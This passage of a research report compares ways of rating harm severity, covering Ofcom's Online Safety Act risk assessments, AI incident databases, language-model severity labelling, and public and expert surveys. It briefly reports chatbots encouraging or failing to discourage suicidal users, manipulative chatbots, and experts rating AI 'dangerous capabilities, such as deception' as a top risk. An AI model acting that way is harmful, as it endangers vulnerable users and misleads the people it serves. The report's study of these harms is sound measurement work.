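Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (December 2025) reported "notable issues" in the 104 assessment records Ofcom had received. Many of the records were comprehensive and well written, according to Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act*. But Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* notes that providers often lacked evidence for their ratings, especially low ones, and that 69 of the 104 records did not name the person responsible.

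One major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed, according to *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) by the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity. No service rated itself high-risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, as techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* also reports.

A low rating may be right for a service with few users or effective controls, but it is less plausible that no service deserved a high one. The Molly Rose Foundation cites research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had come across suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in the previous week. That research measured exposure, not harm, so it does not prove any particular rating wrong.

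The low ratings providers gave themselves are weak evidence of a bias against informational harm, because content about suicide can lead to death. The providers' incentives explain the ratings better. Some safety measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services with medium or high risks, so a provider that rates itself low may have fewer measures to implement.

Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or more information. Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) singles out Snapchat, which materially improved its assessment of illegal content and must now introduce a broad range of safety measures. Ofcom also ordered 30 providers, which together run 43 services, to submit their second-year assessments by 31 July 2026.

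### Would two assessors agree?

The methods differ in who does the rating, what they count and whether a larger number of victims raises the level:

| Method | Who rates | What counts | Do more victims raise the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Software companies and researchers; customers can adjust | An attacker's power over a system | No |
| FIPS 199 | Federal agencies | Effects on the agency and on individuals | Not explicitly |
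| Cyber Monitoring Centre | A committee of experts | Organisations' financial losses | Yes, if they are organisations |
| UN principles and HUDERIA | The company or public body responsible | Effects on people's rights | Yes |
| Malgieri and Santos | Companies and public bodies; courts after the event | The breach, perceptions of it and its consequences | Yes |
| Ofcom | The service, subject to Ofcom's review | Likelihood and impact of illegal or harmful content | Often, but numbers alone do not decide |

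Even with CVSS, where agreement should be easiest because assessors choose from a few fixed answers, Rapid7 attributes some of the variation in scores to assessors' interpretations and biases. A single answer can change the severity level. If one assessor rates the clinic's loss of confidentiality as high and another rates it as low, perhaps because they disagree about how sensitive the exposed files are, the first assessor's score is 7.5 (high) and the second's is 5.3 (medium).

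The Cyber Monitoring Centre avoids conflicting public ratings by having one committee decide them. Its categories are also broad enough that quite different estimates can get the same rating. Its highest estimate for the attacks on the two retailers was over 60% above its lowest, but both fell within Category 2.

Assessors have much more room to disagree under the human rights methods. They could probably agree that the recruitment system ran for a year and wrongly rejected 200 people. It would be harder to agree on how serious the lost opportunity was for each applicant, or how much weight to give the anger of people who share the applicants' background. Written criteria at least make it possible to see where two assessors differ.

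Ofcom's guidance also leaves room for judgement, and Ofcom's disputes with the 11 platforms show that a provider and a regulator can reach different conclusions under the same rules. Ofcom gives providers examples of hypothetical services at different risk levels to reduce such differences.

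## What do AI incident databases show about the kinds and severity of harm?

AI incident databases record harm that AI has reportedly done, whereas risk assessments usually concern harm that might happen. A minority of database entries involve bodily harm, and most of the rest involve informational harm. But the databases depend heavily on news reports, and neither the number of entries nor the severity labels can show that one kind of harm is worse than another.

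### Four collections

Volunteers supply most of the material in the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read. Editors then check that each article describes harm or near harm involving AI, and group reports of the same event into one incident. In the first half of 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents.

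People also choose the cases in AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares AIAAIC's entries to news summaries about topics such as discrimination and deepfakes.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an automated database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models classify each cluster of articles from a news platform as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. It processes news in four-day windows, so it can list an event again if newspapers return to it later. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) also proposes distinguishing incidents, serious incidents and disasters by severity.

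The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database, and a language model run by the company Arcola AI rates the harm in each one. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents.

| Collection | Who enters cases | Main sources | Who rates severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and editors | News, mostly in English | Outside researchers, for some incidents |
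| AIAAIC | Editors | News | Nobody, in the annotations that researchers have analysed |
| OECD monitor | Language models | News clusters | Language models separate actual from potential harm |
| MIT tracker | Nobody; it reuses the AI Incident Database | The same reports | A language model |

The totals depend heavily on how incidents are collected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged records from all three and checked whether the OECD's entries involved actual harm. That left 1,901 incidents, far fewer than the OECD's total alone.

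### Tangible and intangible harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed the AI Harm Framework to make such records comparable. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) say a case of AI harm must have four elements: someone or something that suffers, actual or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The framework therefore includes the case of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona after struggling to classify her, but excludes that of a driverless metro train in Delhi that hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes.

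Hoffmann and Frase's framework divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can observe and verify it. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or lost privacy, cannot be directly observed, although its consequences sometimes can. The framework counts financial loss as tangible, so its division differs from the one between bodily and informational harm. A pensioner who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam suffers tangible harm, as does a pedestrian hit by a car.

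CSET's version for the AI Incident Database has a looser requirement for identifying victims of intangible harm than of tangible harm. Tangible harm must affect a specific victim whom someone could in principle identify, though an injury as minor as scraped skin counts. For intangible harm, annotators need only be able to describe the affected group. One example is people with names common among Black Americans, which triggered more Google advertisements for criminal record checks.

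However, CSET recorded only three kinds of intangible harm in that version: detrimental content, discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It left privacy and psychological harm for possible later editions. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the chosen kinds were frequent, of interest to policymakers and fairly easy to assess. Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm in general. In one case, a camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and it was unclear whether annoyed fans had suffered any harm.

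The choice was practical, but it left no category for distress. CSET also treated harmful content mainly as a cause of other harm. Under its definition, given in the AI Incident Database, detrimental content "in itself is often not harmful" but can lead to injury, damage or loss. That is reasonable for a scam email that nobody answers. But the definition also covers sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, which it fits badly because the people shown can suffer without any further event.

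The 2023 framework has no severity levels because Hoffmann and Frase postponed them, along with a measure of how widely harm spreads. CSET's earlier taxonomy, from 2021, rated severity from negligible to critical. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the results for 100 incidents, each classified by two annotators: 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear. Physical harm occurred or nearly occurred in 17 incidents, psychological harm in 18 and financial harm in 12. Two-thirds of the incidents involved software alone.

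That scale gave more weight to bodily harm than to other kinds. One death was enough for a rating of "severe", but damage to finances or civil liberties had to cause significant disruption across at least a region. A false face match that sent an innocent woman to prison would probably be rated "moderate", the same as a non-fatal injury. The definition of "critical" left out civil liberties. But the annotators did not apply the scale strictly. People died in eight incidents, yet at most seven received one of the top two ratings.

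### Severity labels from a language model

Having two people annotate each incident is slow, so Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, used a language model instead. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports and listed the harms. In the second, it rated those harms without access to the original articles, because journalists' commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. It also wrote a short justification for every decision.

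Mylius adapted CSET's categories into ten types of harm, added privacy, and wrote measurable criteria for each level. An expert survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later reused the scale, and MIT FutureTech published the survey's version in full. Three of its ten columns look like this in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
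|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy in society |
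| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

This scale does not generally underweight financial loss. It puts a loss of $1 million at the same level as one death, while the US Department of Defense's safety standard requires a loss of $10 million for that. At the top level, $100 billion is equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The scale also gives privacy fairly high weight, since leaking one person's identifiable data can rank with a severe injury. It gives less weight to small financial losses, so losing one's entire savings of $9,000 counts as negligible harm, like a bruise. The financial column also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

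The tracker lets users sort incidents by the highest rating in any category, so they can easily treat a given level as equally bad in every category, though Mylius did not claim that it is. The survey's instructions likewise told experts to use the highest level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

The tracker originally had ten harm categories, none of them specifically for distress. It has since gained categories for psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. It still rates each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses.

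Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the rating a human would give. Errors were more common in categories that depend on wording, such as discrimination, than in categories defined by numbers. A two-point error is serious because two points on the scale can separate a severe injury from mass casualties.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, which counts as only "fair", on a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that penalises large disagreements most. The experts then settled their differences, and several language models matched the agreed ratings at least as well as the experts had matched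 each other. This supports using a model to rate more incidents than human reviewers could handle, but the experts' initial agreement is a low standard, and ten incidents are too few to show whether a model consistently underrates a particular kind of harm.

### The tracker's figures for June 2026

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents the tracker covered as of 10 June 2026. The largest group, 567 incidents (38%), involved malicious actors. Failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 314 (21%), discrimination and toxic content for 243 (16%), misinformation for 196 (13%), and privacy and security for 112 (7%). The remaining 66 concerned people's interaction with AI or its social and environmental effects.

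These groups describe risks, so they do not cleanly separate bodily harm from informational harm. Malicious actors include fraudsters and people who build weapons, and a system failure may cause a car crash or a wrongful arrest. *RiskNet* (2026), a separate dataset drawn from news, uses narrower groups. Fraud and manipulation made up 11.75% of its incidents, false information 11.08% and privacy violations 5.92%. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together made up 18.16%.

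Most severity ratings in the tracker are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) had a rating of 1, which includes incidents with no financial loss. Ten had a rating of 5, which on the survey's version of the scale means a loss of at least $100 billion each. Ten such losses would be surprising, so some ratings may be wrong, or the tracker may have used different thresholds.

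Most of the recent growth in reported incidents has been in informational harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

### Ranking harms by order alone

Annotators may agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing on how much worse. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a score that uses only a ranking of harms by severity. It applies the score to 816 annotations that experts made of AIAAIC incidents in March and April 2024. The annotations recorded the type of harm and the group affected, such as users, workers, investors or vulnerable people, but not how severe the harm was.

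To supply the missing severity ratings, Vei and colleagues ranked the affected groups. For each type of harm, they plotted the cumulative share of cases against each group's place in the ranking and used the area under the curve as the score. Suppose the ranking, from least to most severe, is investors, users and vulnerable people. Fraud that affects investors and users equally would score 0.33, while injuries that affect users and vulnerable people equally would score 0.67.

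In AIAAIC's data, political and physical harms scored highest. Violations of human rights and civil liberties were more common, with 40 cases affecting vulnerable groups and 39 affecting users, compared with 22 and 14 for physical harm. Vei and colleagues report that the rankings stayed stable when they changed the order of severity.

The score has two weaknesses as a measure of severity. First, it depends on who suffered rather than on what happened to them, so a vulnerable person's mild annoyance can count for more than an investor's financial ruin. Second, although Vei and colleagues assign no values to the ranks, the score treats them as evenly spaced, which is the kind of assumption they wanted to avoid. The area equals the average rank minus one half, all divided by the number of ranks, so a step from first to second counts as much as a step from second to third.

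Giudici and colleagues later applied the same score to the MIT tracker, where the ranks were real severity ratings from 0 to 5. They also calculated indices that combine direct, indirect and inferred harm. These produced almost the opposite order, as six of the ten types of harm show:

| Type of harm | Score for direct harm | Average rating this implies | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
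| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.370 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 1.37 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The average scores for direct harm mostly reflect how often each harm occurs, because an incident with no physical harm still gets a 1 in that category and pulls the average down. The higher score for lost privacy therefore doesn't show that it is worse than physical injury. A type of harm that was rare but always fatal would score low. The averages are more useful for estimating how common each harm is. Every incident above level 1, the negligible level, scores at least 2, so an average of 1.14 for physical harm means that at most about 14% of incidents involved direct physical harm above that level, provided that few were rated 0. The limit for financial harm was about 22%.

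The combined index is even less informative about severity. It measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five positive levels, whichever level they cluster at. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462. The index for environmental harm is very close to that value because almost no incidents involve such harm. An earlier tracker page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, noted only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest, partly because of these high values, that environmental and physical harms may deserve closer attention.

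### Privacy harm when nothing breaks

Broad databases contain relatively few privacy cases, so a study of privacy incidents alone offers more detail. Veitch and colleagues found 257 such incidents by searching six American, British and Australian news outlets for articles about privacy or surveillance. A second researcher rechecked about one in twelve articles, and the two researchers agreed on whether to include them 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the outlet.

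The team then traced the information in each incident: whose data it was, who collected it, who passed it on, and what harm followed. They developed the categories from the articles instead of starting with a fixed list. They also asked whether any technical or legal measure could have prevented the harm while still letting the people involved achieve their goals.

Privacy-enhancing technologies, such as tools that let a company analyse data without seeing it, often could not have prevented the harm. They aim to provide a service while exposing less data, and Veitch and colleagues found that they do not reduce harm that comes from the service itself. For example, an app that turns photographs of classmates into fake nudes would harm them just as much if its maker never saw the pictures. The companies and institutions best placed to prevent such harm also had the least incentive to do so.

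The team excluded breaches and software faults from the sample, so the systems in it worked as intended. A severity scale that starts from a fault, as CVSS does, would therefore miss these incidents.

### What the news leaves out

A case must pass through six filters to reach a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and its definition of an incident has to cover the case. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, one case in 64 would appear in the database.

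Sudden, dramatic events with an articulate English-speaking victim get into AI incident databases most easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these events with a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

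The way incidents are defined and reported adds to this bias. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden, so gradual harm rarely appears. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that journalists prefer surprising or controversial cases, and that contributors submit only a tiny fraction of those. Companies could fill some of the gaps, but *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) notes that they have little incentive to admit problems where no law requires it, and the reporting laws passed so far are narrow. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that under-reporting may be growing as AI becomes routine and individual failures stop being news.

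These filters probably remove more informational harm than bodily harm. People usually notice a broken leg, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. Bodily harm can also go unnoticed, for example when an AI system misses a patient's tumour. Some informational harm, such as a fake video of a celebrity, readily gets into newspapers. The databases therefore contain plenty of informational harm but overrepresent its most visible forms.

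### Two cases or two million

Mengesha and colleagues show that the number of incidents recorded in a database can be far from the total number of cases. They asked how many conversations involved an AI system encouraging, or failing to discourage, an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Three of the twelve were safety tests, and three more were broad reports rather than single cases.

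They then made their own estimate of how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users, based on figures published by OpenAI and others. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI had tested how often its models responded badly to such messages. Applying these rates to all chatbots gave about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The totals may well be too high, because OpenAI's tests used especially difficult conversations, and most bad responses presumably led to no injury. Even so, the database recorded only a tiny share of them, mainly those that ended in physical harm.

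The trend in incident counts is also misleading. Matching incidents rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, but the estimated number of bad responses rose only about 1.7-fold. Relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third. An incident count depends on how often people use a system, how often it harms them and how often somebody reports the harm.

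Counts are a still weaker guide to severity. One entry may concern a single victim or thousands of families, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where a risk-scoring system wrongly flagged parents for fraud. The choice of sources can also dominate the totals. When *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* combined AIAAIC with databases of software vulnerabilities, 6,297 of the 6,639 labelled incidents were security problems. That share largely reflects how diligently programmers report bugs and can't be used to judge whether a bug is worse than a deepfake.

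Reporting habits also affect average recorded severity. If newspapers covered every minor collision involving a driverless car but only frauds above $1 million, fraud would look more severe than car accidents even if most frauds were small. Victim surveys and company data could correct some of this bias, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend both for harms that are very common or too private to report. Even a complete count would not establish how many drained bank accounts are as bad as one death.

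## Do people and experts judge informational harm to be less severe?

When people read about harm to someone else, they usually rate physical harm as worse than psychological harm. People who have suffered both often disagree. Facebook users in eight countries took fraud and privacy violations very seriously. In a 2026 study, AI experts gave false information one of the highest severity ratings. However, few studies compare bodily harm with other harm of equal severity, or isolate how severe the public thinks harm from AI is.

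### Sorting online harm

Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 40 experts, most of whom worked on content moderation or platform policy, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each participant sorted 20 cards from most to least severe while explaining the order aloud, and could rank cards equally. The cards named categories of online content, such as spam, hate speech, fraud and the coordination of human trafficking, and gave examples of each.

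Most participants thought physical harm could be the most severe of the four types. One expert ranked it above emotional harm because it was "most measurable and proximate", but called emotional harm "a strong second". Another said that people "way underplay emotional harms". The first expert's reason is partly about evidence, since a broken arm is easier to measure than a month of fear but not necessarily worse.

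Participants considered more than the type of harm. Nearly everyone ranked direct harm to children highest, and most thought it worse than coordinated attacks on many adults. Participants were more lenient if the victim had some choice, as when an adult buys drugs. Many considered a harm worse if one event affected more people, but they did not rate a kind of content as more severe just because it was common. This way of judging, like many risk matrices, can miss small harms that happen very often.

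Scheuerman and colleagues studied how people reason about severity, so they did not publish average rankings, and their interviews cannot show how much worse one harm is than another. Their cards also combined types of harm. For example, sextortion, in which someone threatens to release intimate pictures, can terrify a victim and also make her lose her job and relationships.

### Fines for harmful posts

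Some of the same researchers quantified these judgements in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries. Each participant saw 33 of 66 kinds of harmful post and, for each one, named a fine for whoever posted it and a sum that Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers converted each person's answers to a common range and averaged the two sums.

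On a five-point scale of how upsetting the posts were, Americans rated images of child exploitation only 1.9 times as high as clickbait. When measured in money, where participants could name any amount, the ratio was almost 15. A scale with only a few levels can therefore hide large differences in how severe people think harms are.

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the 66 kinds of post into nine groups. The table gives the median rank of six groups, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least:

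| Group of posts | All countries | United States | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups, such as child abuse | 10 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Financial harm, including fraud and privacy violations | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 23 | 27 | 18 |
| Self-harm | 28.5 | 30 | 33 |
| Violence, such as images of mutilated people | 31 | 23 | 46 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 60.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |

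The financial group ranked above the violence group in all eight countries, but the size of the gap varied. Severity rose roughly exponentially with rank, doubling about every 24 places on the curve that Jiang and colleagues fitted to the American answers. On that curve, the American gap of 7.5 places makes financial harm about a quarter more severe than violence, and the Philippine gap of 30.5 places makes it more than twice as severe.

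These results count against the idea that people generally treat informational harm as minor. They do not show that people think fraud is worse than assault, because the violence group included pictures that a user can post without having hurt anyone in them, whereas a fraudulent post is part of the fraud. Asking for answers in money may also have raised the severity ratings for financial offences, since a fine is a natural punishment for fraud. The low median for mass-scale harm is misleading because that group, which contained 13 kinds of post, more than any other, also supplied the largest share of the six worst kinds in every country.

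### Depression and heart disease

A German experiment on illness comes closer to comparing harms of equal severity. Ulbrich and Kröger (2021), in *Willingness to pay for a quality-adjusted life year for depressive disorders*, randomly assigned 967 people to read about either depression or heart disease and asked how much they would pay, once, to avoid a loss of health if health insurance did not exist.

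The loss was the same for both illnesses. In one scenario, a person's health fell by 25 points out of 100 for four years, and in another it fell by 10 points for ten years. Each loss equals one quality-adjusted life year, or one year in full health (0.25 × 4 = 0.1 × 10 = 1). Two further scenarios offered hospital treatment that would prevent 90% of the loss.

| Scenario | Mean payment: depression | Mean payment: heart disease | Would pay nothing: depression | Would pay nothing: heart disease |
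|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points for 4 years, painless treatment | €3,451 | €7,676 | 36% | 27% |
| 10 points for 10 years, painless treatment | €2,892 | €5,766 | 46% | 29% |
| 25 points for 4 years, eight weeks in hospital | €3,610 | €5,832 | 46% | 30% |
| The same, with electroconvulsive therapy or a bypass operation | €3,011 | €6,844 | 53% | 33% |

A few people offered very large sums to avoid heart disease, which inflated the difference between the means. The median payments ranged from €1,000 to €1,500 for depression and from €1,000 to €2,000 for heart disease. People offered significantly more for heart disease in the second and fourth scenarios. Statistical tests gave conflicting results for the first scenario and showed no significant difference in the third. In every scenario, though, people were significantly more likely to pay nothing if the illness was depression.

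This is fairly good evidence that people value a loss of mental health less than an equal loss of physical health, but the illnesses were imperfectly matched. Ulbrich and Kröger included death rates when describing the illnesses, so heart disease may have seemed more frightening for reasons that the 25 points did not capture. Some people may also have doubted that treatment for depression works. Because the experiment dealt only with illness, it is relevant to chatbots that make their users ill but not to those that leak users' messages or lose their savings.

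### Victims and onlookers

Studies of partner violence suggest that the answer also depends on who is judging. Participants in *But, Who Is the Victim Here?* read invented scenarios about a couple and judged physical abuse significantly more serious than psychological abuse. *What you say and what I hear* (Sikström, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which outside observers rated even mild physical violence as more serious than any level of psychological violence.

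Victims, by contrast, tend to judge psychological violence more harmful than physical violence. In another study that Sikström and colleagues cite, 72% of women who had experienced both said the psychological violence had done more harm. In *Lifetime Prevalence of Victimization and Perpetration as Related to Men's Health*, about 500 people who had been victims but not perpetrators rated psychological violence significantly higher than physical violence on a scale from "not burdening" to "very burdening".

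The victims were comparing incidents that differed in severity. Someone who endured years of humiliation and a single slap could reasonably call the humiliation worse, but that would not show that psychological violence is worse in general. This difference explains the observers' ratings less convincingly, since they rated mild physical violence above every level of psychological violence.

Sikström and colleagues tested whether victims' descriptions of violence convey its full severity. They collected 136 written accounts from 71 Americans, half about physical violence and half about psychological violence, and asked the writers to rate how serious each incident was. Another 340 people rated ten accounts each. These readers tended to rate physical violence as more serious than the victims had. Their ratings matched the victims' less closely for psychological violence than for physical violence.

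The researchers' explanation is that a slap hurts whatever the victim thinks of it, while a threat or a sarcastic remark hurts because of what the victim has learned it means. A reader who does not know the couple can easily miss that meaning. Readers' assumptions about men and women also affected their judgments. When the researchers changed the sexes in the accounts, readers were considerably more likely to see violence against a man as severe if they believed the victim was a woman.

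A victim's own rating is not always the right benchmark. In *Perceptual discrepancies in the experience and reporting of violence against children* (2025), social workers rated the violence against children described in written accounts as more severe than the writers did. The researchers suggest that frequent exposure to violence had made the writers less sensitive to it, especially to physical violence.

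Most people who fill in a severity scale are rating harm to someone else. An engineer who reads a complaint about a manipulative chatbot knows even less about the user than readers of these accounts knew about the couple. The engineer may well underrate the harm, but the poor match between readers' and victims' judgments suggests that the engineer could also overrate it.

### Surveys about AI

Several recent surveys of Americans about harm from AI do not measure its severity. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) measured concern about eight situations, including a robot that recommends cancer treatment and AI-generated calls that trick people into giving away credit card details. Concern depends on how likely people think an event is as well as how bad it would be. Someone may worry more about a scam call than a wrong cancer treatment only because scam calls come every week.

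*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) covered 14 material and psychological harms from the use of personal data, including manipulation. Its settings were education and employment, where bodily injury is seldom the main danger. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 202 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 user prompts to AI systems. Their ratings may reflect the user's apparent intentions as well as the damage that could follow. Neither study directly compares the severity of non-physical harms, such as a drained bank account, with that of physical injuries, such as a broken arm.

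### What 272 experts expected

The 2026 study of AI experts did include severity ratings. It used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 AI experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated severity only for those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

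For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), based on what they expected over the next five years. An expert who gave 10 points to level 2, 40 to level 3, 40 to level 4 and 10 to level 5 would have an average of 3.5. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

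The researchers took the levels from a rubric they adapted from the AI Harm Framework and Mylius's scale. Five of its ten columns cover physical harm, infrastructure, property, money and the environment. The other five cover harmful content, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. For example, a worldwide collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic under this rubric even if nobody dies.

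These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

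Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and false information no longer had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Five risks still did: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power.

False information had almost the same average severity as weapons and cyberattacks, but a much lower chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is a better guide to the worst outcomes because the average treats the five severity levels as evenly spaced, although the physical column goes from at most 99 deaths at level 3 to as many as a million at level 4. The difference in the chance of catastrophe is still uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (8.9% to 18.1% for false information and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons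 and cyberattacks).

The absolute figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Experts also disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. The ranking of the risks is less doubtful, because these problems probably affected many of the ratings, though not necessarily equally.

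### How the columns shaped the ratings

The experts' written comments suggest that many of them judged informational risks by financial losses or deaths. One supported a high rating for false information by citing scams in Australia, which cost about $10 billion a year. Another judged overreliance on AI by the cost of a lawyer filing a brief with invented content. A third linked the loss of human autonomy to suicides among people who use chatbots for emotional support. The researchers selected these comments as representative, but they published only three to five for each risk.

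The high rating for false information partly reflects the injuries and losses that experts expect false beliefs to cause, which the survey's definition of the risk mentioned. It therefore doesn't show that experts think a false belief is as bad as an injury. Saeri and colleagues also warn that raters may have focused on one column and neglected others, for instance because money is easy to count.

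They also warn that the harms described at a given level may not be equally bad. A permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that marks the catastrophic level. If so, the rubric underweights political harm at the top of the scale, despite having a column for it.

Experts were also rating the total harm from each risk over five years, so small losses could add up to a catastrophe. The catastrophic threshold in the financial column was $100 billion. One expert calculated that losses would reach this level if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work. Another thought AI scams already exceeded the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years.

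The severity rubric had no column for the harms of overreliance on AI, a risk that includes emotional dependence on chatbots and the weakening of social ties. Overreliance ranked 8th when all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the rankings may differ because risks outside an expert's own field came to mind more easily, or because the experts had concerns that the rubric did not capture.

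The second explanation is plausible because none of the ten columns covers psychological harm, although the researchers had wanted a scale for it. An expert who feared that lonely people would become dependent on chatbots had to express that fear as deaths, financial losses or some other listed harm. But the two rankings came from different groups of experts answering different questions, so the missing column may explain only part of the gap.

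The ratings for AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer, are clearer evidence. The rubric had no column for harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the human rights column. Experts found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and cautioned against taking the low ratings to mean that experts consider the risk unimportant.

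No group of experts used the rubric without its five intangible columns, so the study cannot show how much those columns raised the ratings. The question about top concerns offers a partial check because it did not use the rubric. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and, tied at 21.6%, dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality.

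These experts worried about informational risks without a scale to prompt them. If similar experts rated such risks low in a risk assessment, the wording of its scale would be at least as likely a cause as their own priorities.

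## How do AI companies' safety policies define severe harm?

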